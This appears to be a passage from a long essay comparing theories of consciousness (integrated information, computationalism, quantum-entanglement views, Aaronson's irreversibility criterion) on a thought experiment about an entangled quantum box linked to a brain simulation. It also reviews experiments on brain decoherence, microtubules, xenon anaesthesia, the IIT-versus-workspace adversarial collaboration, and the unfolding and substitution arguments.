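The table assumes that the computer is classical, that it sends only sign flips, that the box stays isolated and that nothing comes back.

| | The simulation | The box | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Not conscious, because the computer consists of many small tensor factors | Not conscious if it is below the minimum size; otherwise it depends on a structure he hasn't defined | Not one mind, because they are separate factors |
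| Georgiev | Not one mind, because its parts have states of their own | One mind without memory, because its pure state does not factor | Not one mind, because their joint state is a product |
| Arkhipov | Unclear, because nobody knows how separable the computer's variables are | Slightly conscious, if the particles are the right variables | Not one conscious system, because their joint state factors |
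| Integrated information theory (IIT) | Probably not conscious as a whole, because the computer breaks up into small complexes | Undetermined, because IIT has no settled measure for whole quantum systems | Not conscious, because the box has no effect on the computer |
| Computation | Conscious, if it carries out the right computation | Not conscious, because it only tracks whether a count is even or odd | The simulation's mind and no other, because the box adds nothing to the computation |
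| Irreversibility (Aaronson) | Not conscious, because someone could copy it and predict what it will do | Not conscious, because someone could undo every change in it | Not conscious, because the box doesn't affect what the computer does |

The commenter asked whether adding the box would make an unconscious simulation conscious, and none of the six criteria gives a reason to think it would. The criteria differ on whether the simulation was already conscious and whether the box has an experience of its own.

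If it does, the experience would have very little to do with the simulated woman. Georgiev identifies a mind with its quantum state, so the plus and minus states would presumably be different experiences, but the difference would reflect only whether the count of 1s was even or odd. If the box then reached his energy threshold and collapsed to all 0s or all 1s, the two outcomes would be equally likely for either sign, so her thoughts wouldn't even influence the choice he attributes to the box.

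The verdict on the box is the least secure part of Arkhipov's row. He calls a system that receives inputs and returns nothing an "appendix" of whatever supplies the inputs, with no consciousness of its own. His argument allows for randomness, but it holds only if every part of the system depends only on the inputs. It may not apply to the box, because the particles were prepared in a way that correlates them whatever the computer sends. He also excludes particles that remain entangled after they stop interacting from his claim that non-interacting systems are unconscious. But he thinks the amount of consciousness should be the same in every mathematical basis. If that includes the redefinition that turns the box into *n* separate factors, the amount must be zero.

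IIT's verdict on the simulation doesn't depend on what the woman is thinking. *What we are is more than what we do* predicts that a computer would break up into many parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* disputes the conclusion that a digitally simulated brain would lack consciousness, so someone sympathetic to integration as a criterion needn't accept every cell in that row.

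IIT is harder to apply to the box. Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, began adapting it to interacting quantum systems. They found that Φ could be zero in some cases, while in others its logarithm grew in proportion to the size of the system. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* objects that their translation isn't the only possible one, and that it disagrees with the standard theory even when a quantum system changes in an essentially classical way. It offers a replacement only for mechanisms within a system, and leaves open whether IIT is compatible with quantum mechanics. The particles also need not interact once they are entangled, and if they don't, there may be no causal influence for IIT to measure.

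Letting the box leak changes some of these verdicts, though not the computational one. On Georgiev's rule, the box no longer has its own mind, because the pure state now belongs to a larger system that includes the stray particle. Arkhipov's non-separable group also grows to include the particle. Porter can't say whether the factor grows or the world jumps to smaller factors. For Aaronson, the leak removes one reason to deny that the box is conscious, since nobody can undo the box's changes once the stray particle is out of reach. But his condition is only a necessary one, and the box still resembles a Geiger counter, with random results whose statistics anyone can calculate.

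### Sending the outputs back

Suppose the computer now receives the box's outputs. If an experimenter measures the particles directly, they come out all 0 or all 1 with even odds, whatever the sign, so the computer receives a random bit unrelated to anything it sent. If the experimenter applies Hadamard gates first, the outputs reveal whether the computer has sent an even or odd number of 1s, which it could have recorded in a single memory cell. Other measurements give a noisy version of the same information. Measuring the particles one by one also ends their entanglement, so the experimenter has to prepare the box again for each output.

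A more elaborate box could do useful work, such as a quantum calculation that would take the computer far too long. On the computational view, a box that did the job of some simulated neurons would become part of the conscious system because of the job it did, and so would an unentangled device that did the same job.

Porter's verdict could change the most. A computer that sent inputs to a suitable box and acted on its outputs would have the same layout that the brain has in his theory, with many small factors serving one big one. The box would then be the self and the simulation its unconscious machinery, and what the simulated woman said would depend partly on a conscious being. That being is unlikely to be her, because the computer already simulates her whole brain. The sign-flip box also seems far too simple to have the sensations and thoughts that Porter requires.

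Under IIT, whether the pair can have integrated information depends on which output the computer receives. A coin toss doesn't depend on what the computer sent, so there is still no feedback loop, and the two can be separated without loss. The even-or-odd output does create a loop, so the pair could have some integrated information. But if the returned bit affects only one unit, replacing that bit with noise at most halves the probability of the computer's next state. By IIT's classical formula, cutting that connection loses at most log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Arkhipov's argument about one-way systems also no longer applies once the computer's later states depend on the box.

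Georgiev would presumably attribute an undetermined output to the box's free choice. The computer would still be many minds rather than one, because receiving a classical result doesn't entangle the computer's parts.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* contains a close parallel to the case with outputs returned. An AI program on an ordinary computer converses as well as a person. A gerbil runs around in a box across the room, and motion sensors send its movements to the computer, which uses them to decide between options that seem about equally good. The example is an objection to Aaronson's account of freedom. On that account, someone is free only if other people can't assign even reliable probabilities to what they will do. The gerbil seems to supply this unpredictability, so the program would be free while connected to it and would lose its freedom if someone unplugged the sensors.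 Aaronson calls this the most serious argument specifically against his account.

He answers that one could replace the gerbil with another gerbil, a random number generator or nothing at all, and the computer would still be running the same program. The gerbil is therefore part of the program's surroundings. Perhaps replacing the sources of noise in a brain this way would always change how the person thinks, though he regards that as a question for neuroscience.

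The argument is about freedom, but it also applies to Aaronson's condition on consciousness, because he says that a computer with a quantum random number generator can still have a clean digital abstraction layer. In reply to a reader who worried about simulations that talk about consciousness, he suggested running a second copy of the program on another computer. Given the same questions and random numbers, it would give the same answers. Someone could also record the quantum box's outputs and supply them to a second copy, so on his view, returning the outputs to the simulation doesn't by itself make it conscious. The simulation could count as conscious only if the box were so involved in the simulated woman's thinking that nobody could copy or replace the box and still predict her behaviour.

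### What a completed theory would have to specify

Porter thought a completed theory would settle the commenter's question about the box like any other empirical question. If the theory implied that every factor in the box was below the minimum size, the box would certainly not be conscious. If the box might contain big factors, the analysis would be more complicated but of the same general kind. He also expected the theory to determine, from a physical description of a system, whether big factors would form in it.

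To give an answer about the box, the theory would have to supply at least the following:

- A division of the box into parts, and a rule for when factors form, merge and separate. Otherwise the same particles could be one factor or *n*.
- The structure that makes a factor conscious, defined exactly enough to give a minimum size and to say which of the factors above that size qualify.
- A map from states to experiences. It would have to say whether the plus and minus states feel different, and whether (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 is one experience or a superposition of two.
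- A treatment of leaks, including how much entanglement with the surroundings it takes to enlarge a mind or end it.
- A rule for connections, so that we know whether a computer that sends signals to the box, or receives them, belongs to the same subject.

Applying the theory would also require knowing the box's state. No measurement on a single box can reveal an unknown quantum state, so the experimenters would have to rely on how they prepared the box or test many identically prepared boxes. To check the sign by counting 1s, they would need a correct result from every particle, and losing even one out of 10²⁰ would make the count useless.

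If they had all of this, the completed theory would give a definite answer, and Porter is right that reaching it would be ordinary scientific work. But the answer would be only as credible as the theory. Georgiev's rule already gives an answer for the isolated box, since it counts as one mind any pure state that doesn't factor, and giving an answer is no reason to believe the rule.

Porter's answer depends on the theory being well tested, but we can't test it on the box, because nothing that comes out shows whether anything inside is conscious. Still, physicists use general relativity to describe the interior of black holes, from which nobody could send back a report, because the theory has done well where they can check it. A theory of consciousness that had done equally well with human beings would give us some reason to accept what it implies about the box, though less if a rival theory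 fitted the same human evidence and implied the opposite.

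## What experiments could decide between the criteria

Waking people are conscious, so an experiment can refute a proposed necessary condition for consciousness by showing that waking human brains don't meet it. The quantum box can't be used this way, because nobody can check whether it is conscious. Porter's and Georgiev's views are the most at risk from experiments on brains, because they require large entangled systems in a warm, wet brain.

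### Are there large entangled states in the brain?

*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how quickly superpositions in a brain would decohere. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a superposition of firing and not firing puts each of those ions in two places about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to record where an ion is. One ion would keep its superposition for around 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, but disturbing any one of the million destroys the superposition of the whole neuron, so the neuron's superposition would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

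Porter considers microtubules, which are protein tubes, the best candidate. Tegmark imagined an electrical disturbance in two places at once along one of these tubes. The nearest ion outside the tube would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The processes that matter for thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times as long.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing. But they argued that Tegmark had modelled the wrong process in microtubules. In the theory of Penrose and Hameroff, each protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and the atomic nuclei in the two shapes are only about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart. Tegmark had assumed a separation of 24 nanometres, about ten million times as large. In his formula, halving the separation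 doubles the superposition's lifetime, so this change alone gives about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Other corrections, and then assumptions about how water and gel shield the microtubules, lengthen the lifetime further.

| Superposition | Estimated lifetime in seconds | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ | Tegmark |
| A disturbance in two places along a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
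| Microtubule proteins in two slightly different shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same proteins, shielded by ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |

Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, when one would expect the opposite. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this objection contains a mistake about temperature.

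The longer-lived superpositions involve less entanglement. Even at absolute zero, a nucleus in a molecule is spread over a region thousands of times wider than a femtometre, so two positions a femtometre apart correspond to almost the same quantum state. This similarity makes their superposition hard to disturb, but it also means each nucleus is only very slightly entangled with the rest. The entanglement could add up over many nuclei, though a theory in which a mind is an entangled whole would have to specify how much is enough.

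Tegmark's more general argument against quantum minds is that even if some undiscovered part of the brain stayed coherent for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons to create conscious experience. This is too strong, because neurons destroy only the superpositions between states that affect them differently. If they register only whether the two qubits in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 agree, the pair's state is unchanged. A large entangled system could therefore exchange some information with neurons and stay coherent, but it would need to be shielded from almost every other kind of interaction.

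Porter welcomed Tegmark's "quantitative skepticism" but didn't think a few pages of calculation could rule out every kind of quantum brain. He correctly pointed out that some materials have long-range quantum order despite local disorder. But he also expected the factor that contains a mind to last as long as the brain, and even the most favourable estimate in the table is a tenth of a second. Something would have to keep renewing the entanglement, as a power supply keeps a laser going. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the cell's energy supply could do this.

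Some quantum theories of mind don't need coherence to last. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark's paper with one of the same name, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), saying that his own theory relies on heavy decoherence. Short coherence lifetimes are therefore evidence against theories like Porter's, but not against every quantum theory of mind.

### Newer evidence from microtubules and brain scans

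Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that experiments have superseded Tegmark's calculation. In one experiment, researchers used light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in microtubules, and measured how far the energy travelled. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres, and that two anaesthetics shortened the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. In another experiment, large networks of tryptophan gave off ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance.

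These are quantum effects at room temperature, but 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one of the protein units that make up a microtubule. The experimenters also attributed the shortening to changes in how the surrounding material screens electrical interactions, an explanation that does not require an entangled mind. Ma and Wang (2026) add in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that most of this evidence comes from material outside a living brain. Every molecule depends on quantum mechanics, so Porter needs evidence of a single entangled system large enough to hold a person's experience.

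Wiest thinks there is direct evidence of an entangled process in the brain. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez scanned people with an unusual kind of magnetic resonance imaging, designed to suppress ordinary signals, and found small signals that followed the heartbeat. The signals were present when people were awake, weaker when they slept, and correlated with performance on memory tests. Kerskens and Pérez inferred that some entangled process in the brain had entangled the nuclear spins in the brain's water.

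Wiest says that the main critic of this inference offered no classical explanation of the signal. According to Ma and Wang, however, the critic proposed that pulsation, blood flow and well-known magnetic interactions between distant molecules could produce similar signals, and that small changes to the scanning procedure could create or remove them. Ma and Wang know of no independent replication. Since heartbeats move blood and tissue in every part of the brain, a signal that follows the heartbeat is weak evidence for entanglement until someone rules out these classical causes.

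### What anaesthesia can show

Porter suggested that anyone developing a theory of consciousness should look at general anaesthesia. An anaesthetic reversibly removes experience while hardly changing the brain's anatomy, and patients can later say what they remember. Any physical property that a criterion requires should be present before the anaesthetic takes effect and return before the patient wakes up.

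Xenon is useful for this because it is an anaesthetic with several stable *isotopes*, whose atoms have the same electrons but different nuclei. Some of these nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them slightly magnetic. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups, gave each group a different isotope, and measured the concentration at which half the mice could no longer turn over when placed on their backs. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives these concentrations as 70 and 72 per cent for the two isotopes without spin, and 99 and 105 per cent for the two with spin, which means the isotopes with spin were about 70 per cent as potent as those without.

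The difference is strikingly large for isotopes that are chemically almost identical and differ very little in mass. But mice can't breathe 99 or 105 per cent xenon at normal pressure and still get oxygen, so those figures can't be ordinary breathing concentrations. Hartmut Neven and colleagues build on the result in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), but add the caution "if confirmed".

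A real difference in anesthetic potency between xenon isotopes could come from a quantum process involving only a few spins, without a large entangled system. Some chemical reactions pass through a *radical pair*, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of the two electrons affect what the reaction produces, and a nearby nucleus with spin can change the outcome. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* shows that a model of this kind can reproduce the differences in potency. The process could affect consciousness simply by changing the chemistry of neurons.

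The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a larger role for nuclear spins. He suggests that clusters of calcium and phosphate protect entangled phosphorus nuclei and carry them into different neurons, where they help the neurons release chemical signals together. Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed such entanglement. They also describe an experiment in which lowering calcium in the brains of mice deepened anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed the effect, with no significant difference between calcium nuclei with spin and those without.

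Other researchers have used drugs to test whether microtubules matter for consciousness. In Wiest's laboratory, Khan, Huang and colleagues repeatedly anaesthetised eight male rats with isoflurane and recorded how long each took to lose the ability to turn over (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024). After three to six sessions, each rat received epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. In later sessions the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight were slower, and the standardised effect size of 1.9 is large.

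The people taking the measurements didn't know which injections contained the drug, but the drug sessions always came after the control sessions, so the rats might have become more tolerant of isoflurane by then. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could add about 40 seconds at most, too little to explain the whole delay. But without eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay falls to 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain all of it.

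Four other rats, which never received epothilone B, make tolerance harder to dismiss. Their average time also rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days of sessions. After a break of 41 days, it rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the drugged rats. At that rate, it would rise by 72 seconds over the 16 days that Khan and colleagues used for their own estimate. Other estimates from these four rats weaken the case for tolerance, and the rats were older and had a different schedule, so they don't prove that the drug did nothing. A group without the drug, on the same schedule as the drugged rats, would give a much clearer answer.

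Ma and Wang report that later work with other microtubule drugs in mice broadly agreed with the rat study, though they still want larger, preregistered experiments from independent laboratories. Surgical patients who had taken a related group of cancer drugs needed more opioids and had a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut, but they didn't need more anaesthetic.

Even if all of this holds up, a drug that affects microtubules could change ordinary signalling between cells, because microtubules also carry materials inside neurons. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with classical theories, but consider it better evidence for theories that predict a direct role for microtubules. That is reasonable, but *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports the objection that microtubules are also found in plant cells and in parts of the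 brain that don't contribute to conscious experience. The presence of microtubules alone therefore can't be the criterion.

Even if we proved that anaesthetics break up a large entangled state, we would still not know which entangled states are experiences, why one feels like pain and another like the sight of red, or whether an entangled system that isn't part of a brain would feel anything. The entangled state might only help human neurons carry out the computation that consciousness depends on.

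### Integrated information against the global workspace

An *adversarial collaboration* is an experiment that supporters of rival theories plan together, agreeing in advance which results would count against each theory. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published one in *Nature* that compared integrated information theory (IIT) with global neuronal workspace theory. In the version of workspace theory it tested, the front of the cortex plays a central role in broadcasting information across the brain. IIT's supporters expect the most integrated part of the brain to be at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks.

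The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the skulls of people with epilepsy.

| | Integrated information theory expected | Workspace theory expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
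| Where the activity shows what someone sees | The back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the front | The front as well as the back | The front showed some features, such as the kind of image, but not others, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout, and the front mostly lacked the second burst |
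| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | The front and the visual areas, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back, but some between the front and the visual areas |

The experiment found neither the synchrony that IIT predicted nor the second burst that workspace theory predicted, which is a problem for both theories. IIT's supporters can point out that electrodes placed for medical reasons cover only part of the cortex, so the synchrony might have gone undetected.

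*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* also tested less than its title might suggest. Participants could see every image clearly, so the experiment compared different conscious experiences and did not compare consciousness with its absence. The researchers did not calculate Φ. The predictions combined each theory with assumptions about human anatomy, so a prediction might have failed because those assumptions were wrong.

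For the same reason, the results have almost no bearing on computers or entangled particles, which have no cortex. Even if every prediction about the back of the cortex had succeeded, the relevant property might still have been the computation those neurons perform rather than their integration. Choosing between the two would require testing the general principle in systems where integration and computation vary independently.

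### Joining observers to quantum devices

If consciousness changes how matter behaves, physicists might be able to detect it without relying on anyone's report. Kent (2016), in *Quanta and Qualia*, argues that this possibility is worth taking seriously. Like Georgiev, he thinks experience must have physical effects, because evolution could not otherwise explain why eating is usually pleasant and injury painful. If experience had no physical effects, creatures could have escaped tigers just as well while feeling nothing, or while enjoying their injuries.

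He concludes that conscious observers may deviate slightly from ordinary quantum dynamics, and that physicists should do more quantum experiments that involve observers, such as looking for interference in a system that includes something that might be conscious. It would be remarkable if interference disappeared for observers but remained for equally large and complex systems that nobody thinks are conscious.

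Kent acknowledges that equations giving experience a physical effect might work equally well with pain and pleasure exchanged, so they might not explain why injuries hurt. His argument also assumes that experience isn't identical with a physical property, which Porter and the functionalists can both deny. The experiments would still be useful, because Porter's jumps and Georgiev's energy threshold also imply departures from ordinary quantum dynamics. If a large entangled system stayed coherent above Georgiev's threshold, his theory would be wrong regardless of any claims about minds.

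Neven and colleagues propose that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, and that a larger superposition allows a richer experience. They hope to test this by coupling quantum states in a person's brain to a quantum processor and asking whether the person reports an expanded experience. If the relevant part of the brain had 10 qubits and the processor had another 10, describing their joint state would take 2²⁰ amplitudes (about a million), compared with 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) for the brain's qubits alone. They regard the xenon experiment as a simpler first step that might help identify which part of the brain to connect.

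The plan needs a coherent link to a living brain, which nobody can yet make, and the person's reports would be hard to interpret. Suppose one qubit in the brain and one in the processor are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The brain's qubit has the same reduced state as it would if the two were only classically correlated, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. As long as the processor doesn't act on the brain, the entanglement can't affect what the person says. If the processor does act on the brain, a change in her reports might come from that influence, as it would with a drug or an ordinary electrical implant.

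In *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2023), Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel propose an experiment based on Wigner's thought experiment about an observer inside a quantum system. Their observer is an artificial agent with human-level intelligence, running on a large quantum computer, so the experiment needs no link to a brain.

The experimenters share many entangled pairs of particles between two distant laboratories. In one laboratory, the agent measures its particle and has a thought about the result. An experimenter outside then either asks the agent what it saw or reverses the whole computation and measures the particle differently. The reversal erases the agent's thought. In the other laboratory, experimenters choose which measurement to make on their own particle. After many runs, the experimenters compare the results from both laboratories.

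Wiseman and colleagues show that the correlations must stay within certain limits if four assumptions are true. Roughly, the assumptions are that the effects of a choice travel no faster than light, that thoughts depend on physical processes, that one's own thoughts are absolutely real, and that the thoughts of an agent with human-level abilities are just as real. Quantum mechanics predicts that the correlations will exceed the limits. If they do, at least one assumption is false.

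The experiment wouldn't show which assumption to reject. Aaronson could reject the assumption about the agent, because on his proposal a computation that someone can reverse isn't conscious. A computational functionalist would want to keep that assumption and reject another. A supporter of many worlds could deny that the agent has only one real thought about the result. If the correlations unexpectedly stayed within the limits, and technical faults weren't responsible, that would be better evidence that thinking systems cause collapse. No quantum computer is yet close to running such an agent.

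### Changing the physics and keeping the reports

Most of these tests compare a physical measurement with what someone says or does, which limits what they can establish. Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog made this point against IIT in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Any network with feedback can be "unfolded" over a limited time into one without feedback, which uses new components for each step, like Kanai and Ma's machine. Units A and B, which copy each other's last state, become 20 units over ten steps. Unfolding an hour of a human brain at a thousand steps a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ artificial neurons, an enormous but finite number.

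The argument then goes as follows:

1. Scientists find out what other people experience from their reports and other behaviour.
2. The unfolded network gives the same reports as the original in response to the same inputs.
3. No experiment that relies on those reports can therefore show that the two differ in experience.
4. IIT implies that they do differ, because the network without feedback has no integrated information.

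Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is false if we trust the unfolded network's reports, and can't be tested scientifically if we don't. They apply the same reasoning to any theory that makes consciousness depend on feedback regardless of what the feedback does.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised this in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021). Call the experience that a theory predicts from a system's internal workings *pred*, and the experience that scientists infer from its reports *inf*. The theory fails a test if the two differ. Now suppose that we can replace a system o with another system o′ that gives the same reports but has different internal workings, so that

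inf(o′) = inf(o), but pred(o′) ≠ pred(o).

If the theory passes for o, then pred(o) = inf(o), so pred(o′) ≠ inf(o′) and the theory fails for o′.

This *substitution argument* applies to many theories besides IIT. For Porter, o might be a brain with one big tensor factor and o′ a classical simulation made of many small ones. For Aaronson, o′ might be a simulation that someone can copy and rewind. For a functionalist who cares about the algorithm, o′ might be a lookup table. Only theories that infer experience from the reports alone avoid the argument completely, but for them *pred* and *inf* can never differ, so no experiment of this kind could refute them even if they were false.

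The most natural reply is that we shouldn't trust every report. Porter already thinks that a simulated woman who says she is conscious is mistaken, so her statement doesn't refute him. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun defend IIT similarly, arguing that scientists can develop a theory from their own experience and from people with brains like theirs, then use it to judge stranger systems. This is reasonable, since a broken thermometer doesn't refute a theory of heat. But physicists can check a thermometer with other instruments, while the theory under test may be the only ground for rejecting the report.

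Nobody has carried out these substitutions, and in living people, changes to the brain usually change reports too, so experiments can still rule out many bad theories. If Φ were high in deep anaesthesia and low in people having vivid conversations, that would be strong evidence against IIT, whether or not an unfolded brain was possible. The substitution argument therefore still allows a science of human consciousness. It mainly weakens inferences from humans to systems with very different internal structures.

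### Extending a human result to other systems

A waking human brain has feedback, carries out complicated computations, and leaves irreversible records, and no one has ruled out that it also contains entangled states that matter. If an experiment showed that several of these properties disappear together when someone loses consciousness, it would support each of the corresponding criteria equally. It would not help us choose between them for a computer that has only one of the properties.

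Researchers could try to separate the properties within one person. Suppose surgeons replaced part of a woman's visual cortex with an implant that did the same job without feedback. If the implant worked perfectly, she would say she saw as well as before. A functionalist who cares only about what the replaced part does would believe her. A supporter of IIT might say that she had lost part of her visual experience without noticing, like Chalmers's Joe. Most people would probably believe her, which gives the functionalist some support, but the two sides already disagree about the same judgement in Joe's case.

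Extending a criterion to a new system is safer when the system resembles a human in every respect that matters under the rival criteria. A monkey's brain has much the same kinds of neurons, feedback and chemistry as ours, so the criteria mostly lead to similar conclusions about it. A digital brain simulation shares a brain's organisation but not its physical construction, and a box of entangled particles may share neither.

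Chandaria and colleagues combined different theories of consciousness with evidence about present-day language models to estimate the probability that the models are conscious. Their estimates ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much weight they gave to each level of description and how they read the evidence. They present these figures to show how sensitive the result is to its assumptions, not as a measured range. More experiments on people could narrow the range if the results favoured one level of description over another, but not if they only confirmed that human brains have the right properties at every level.
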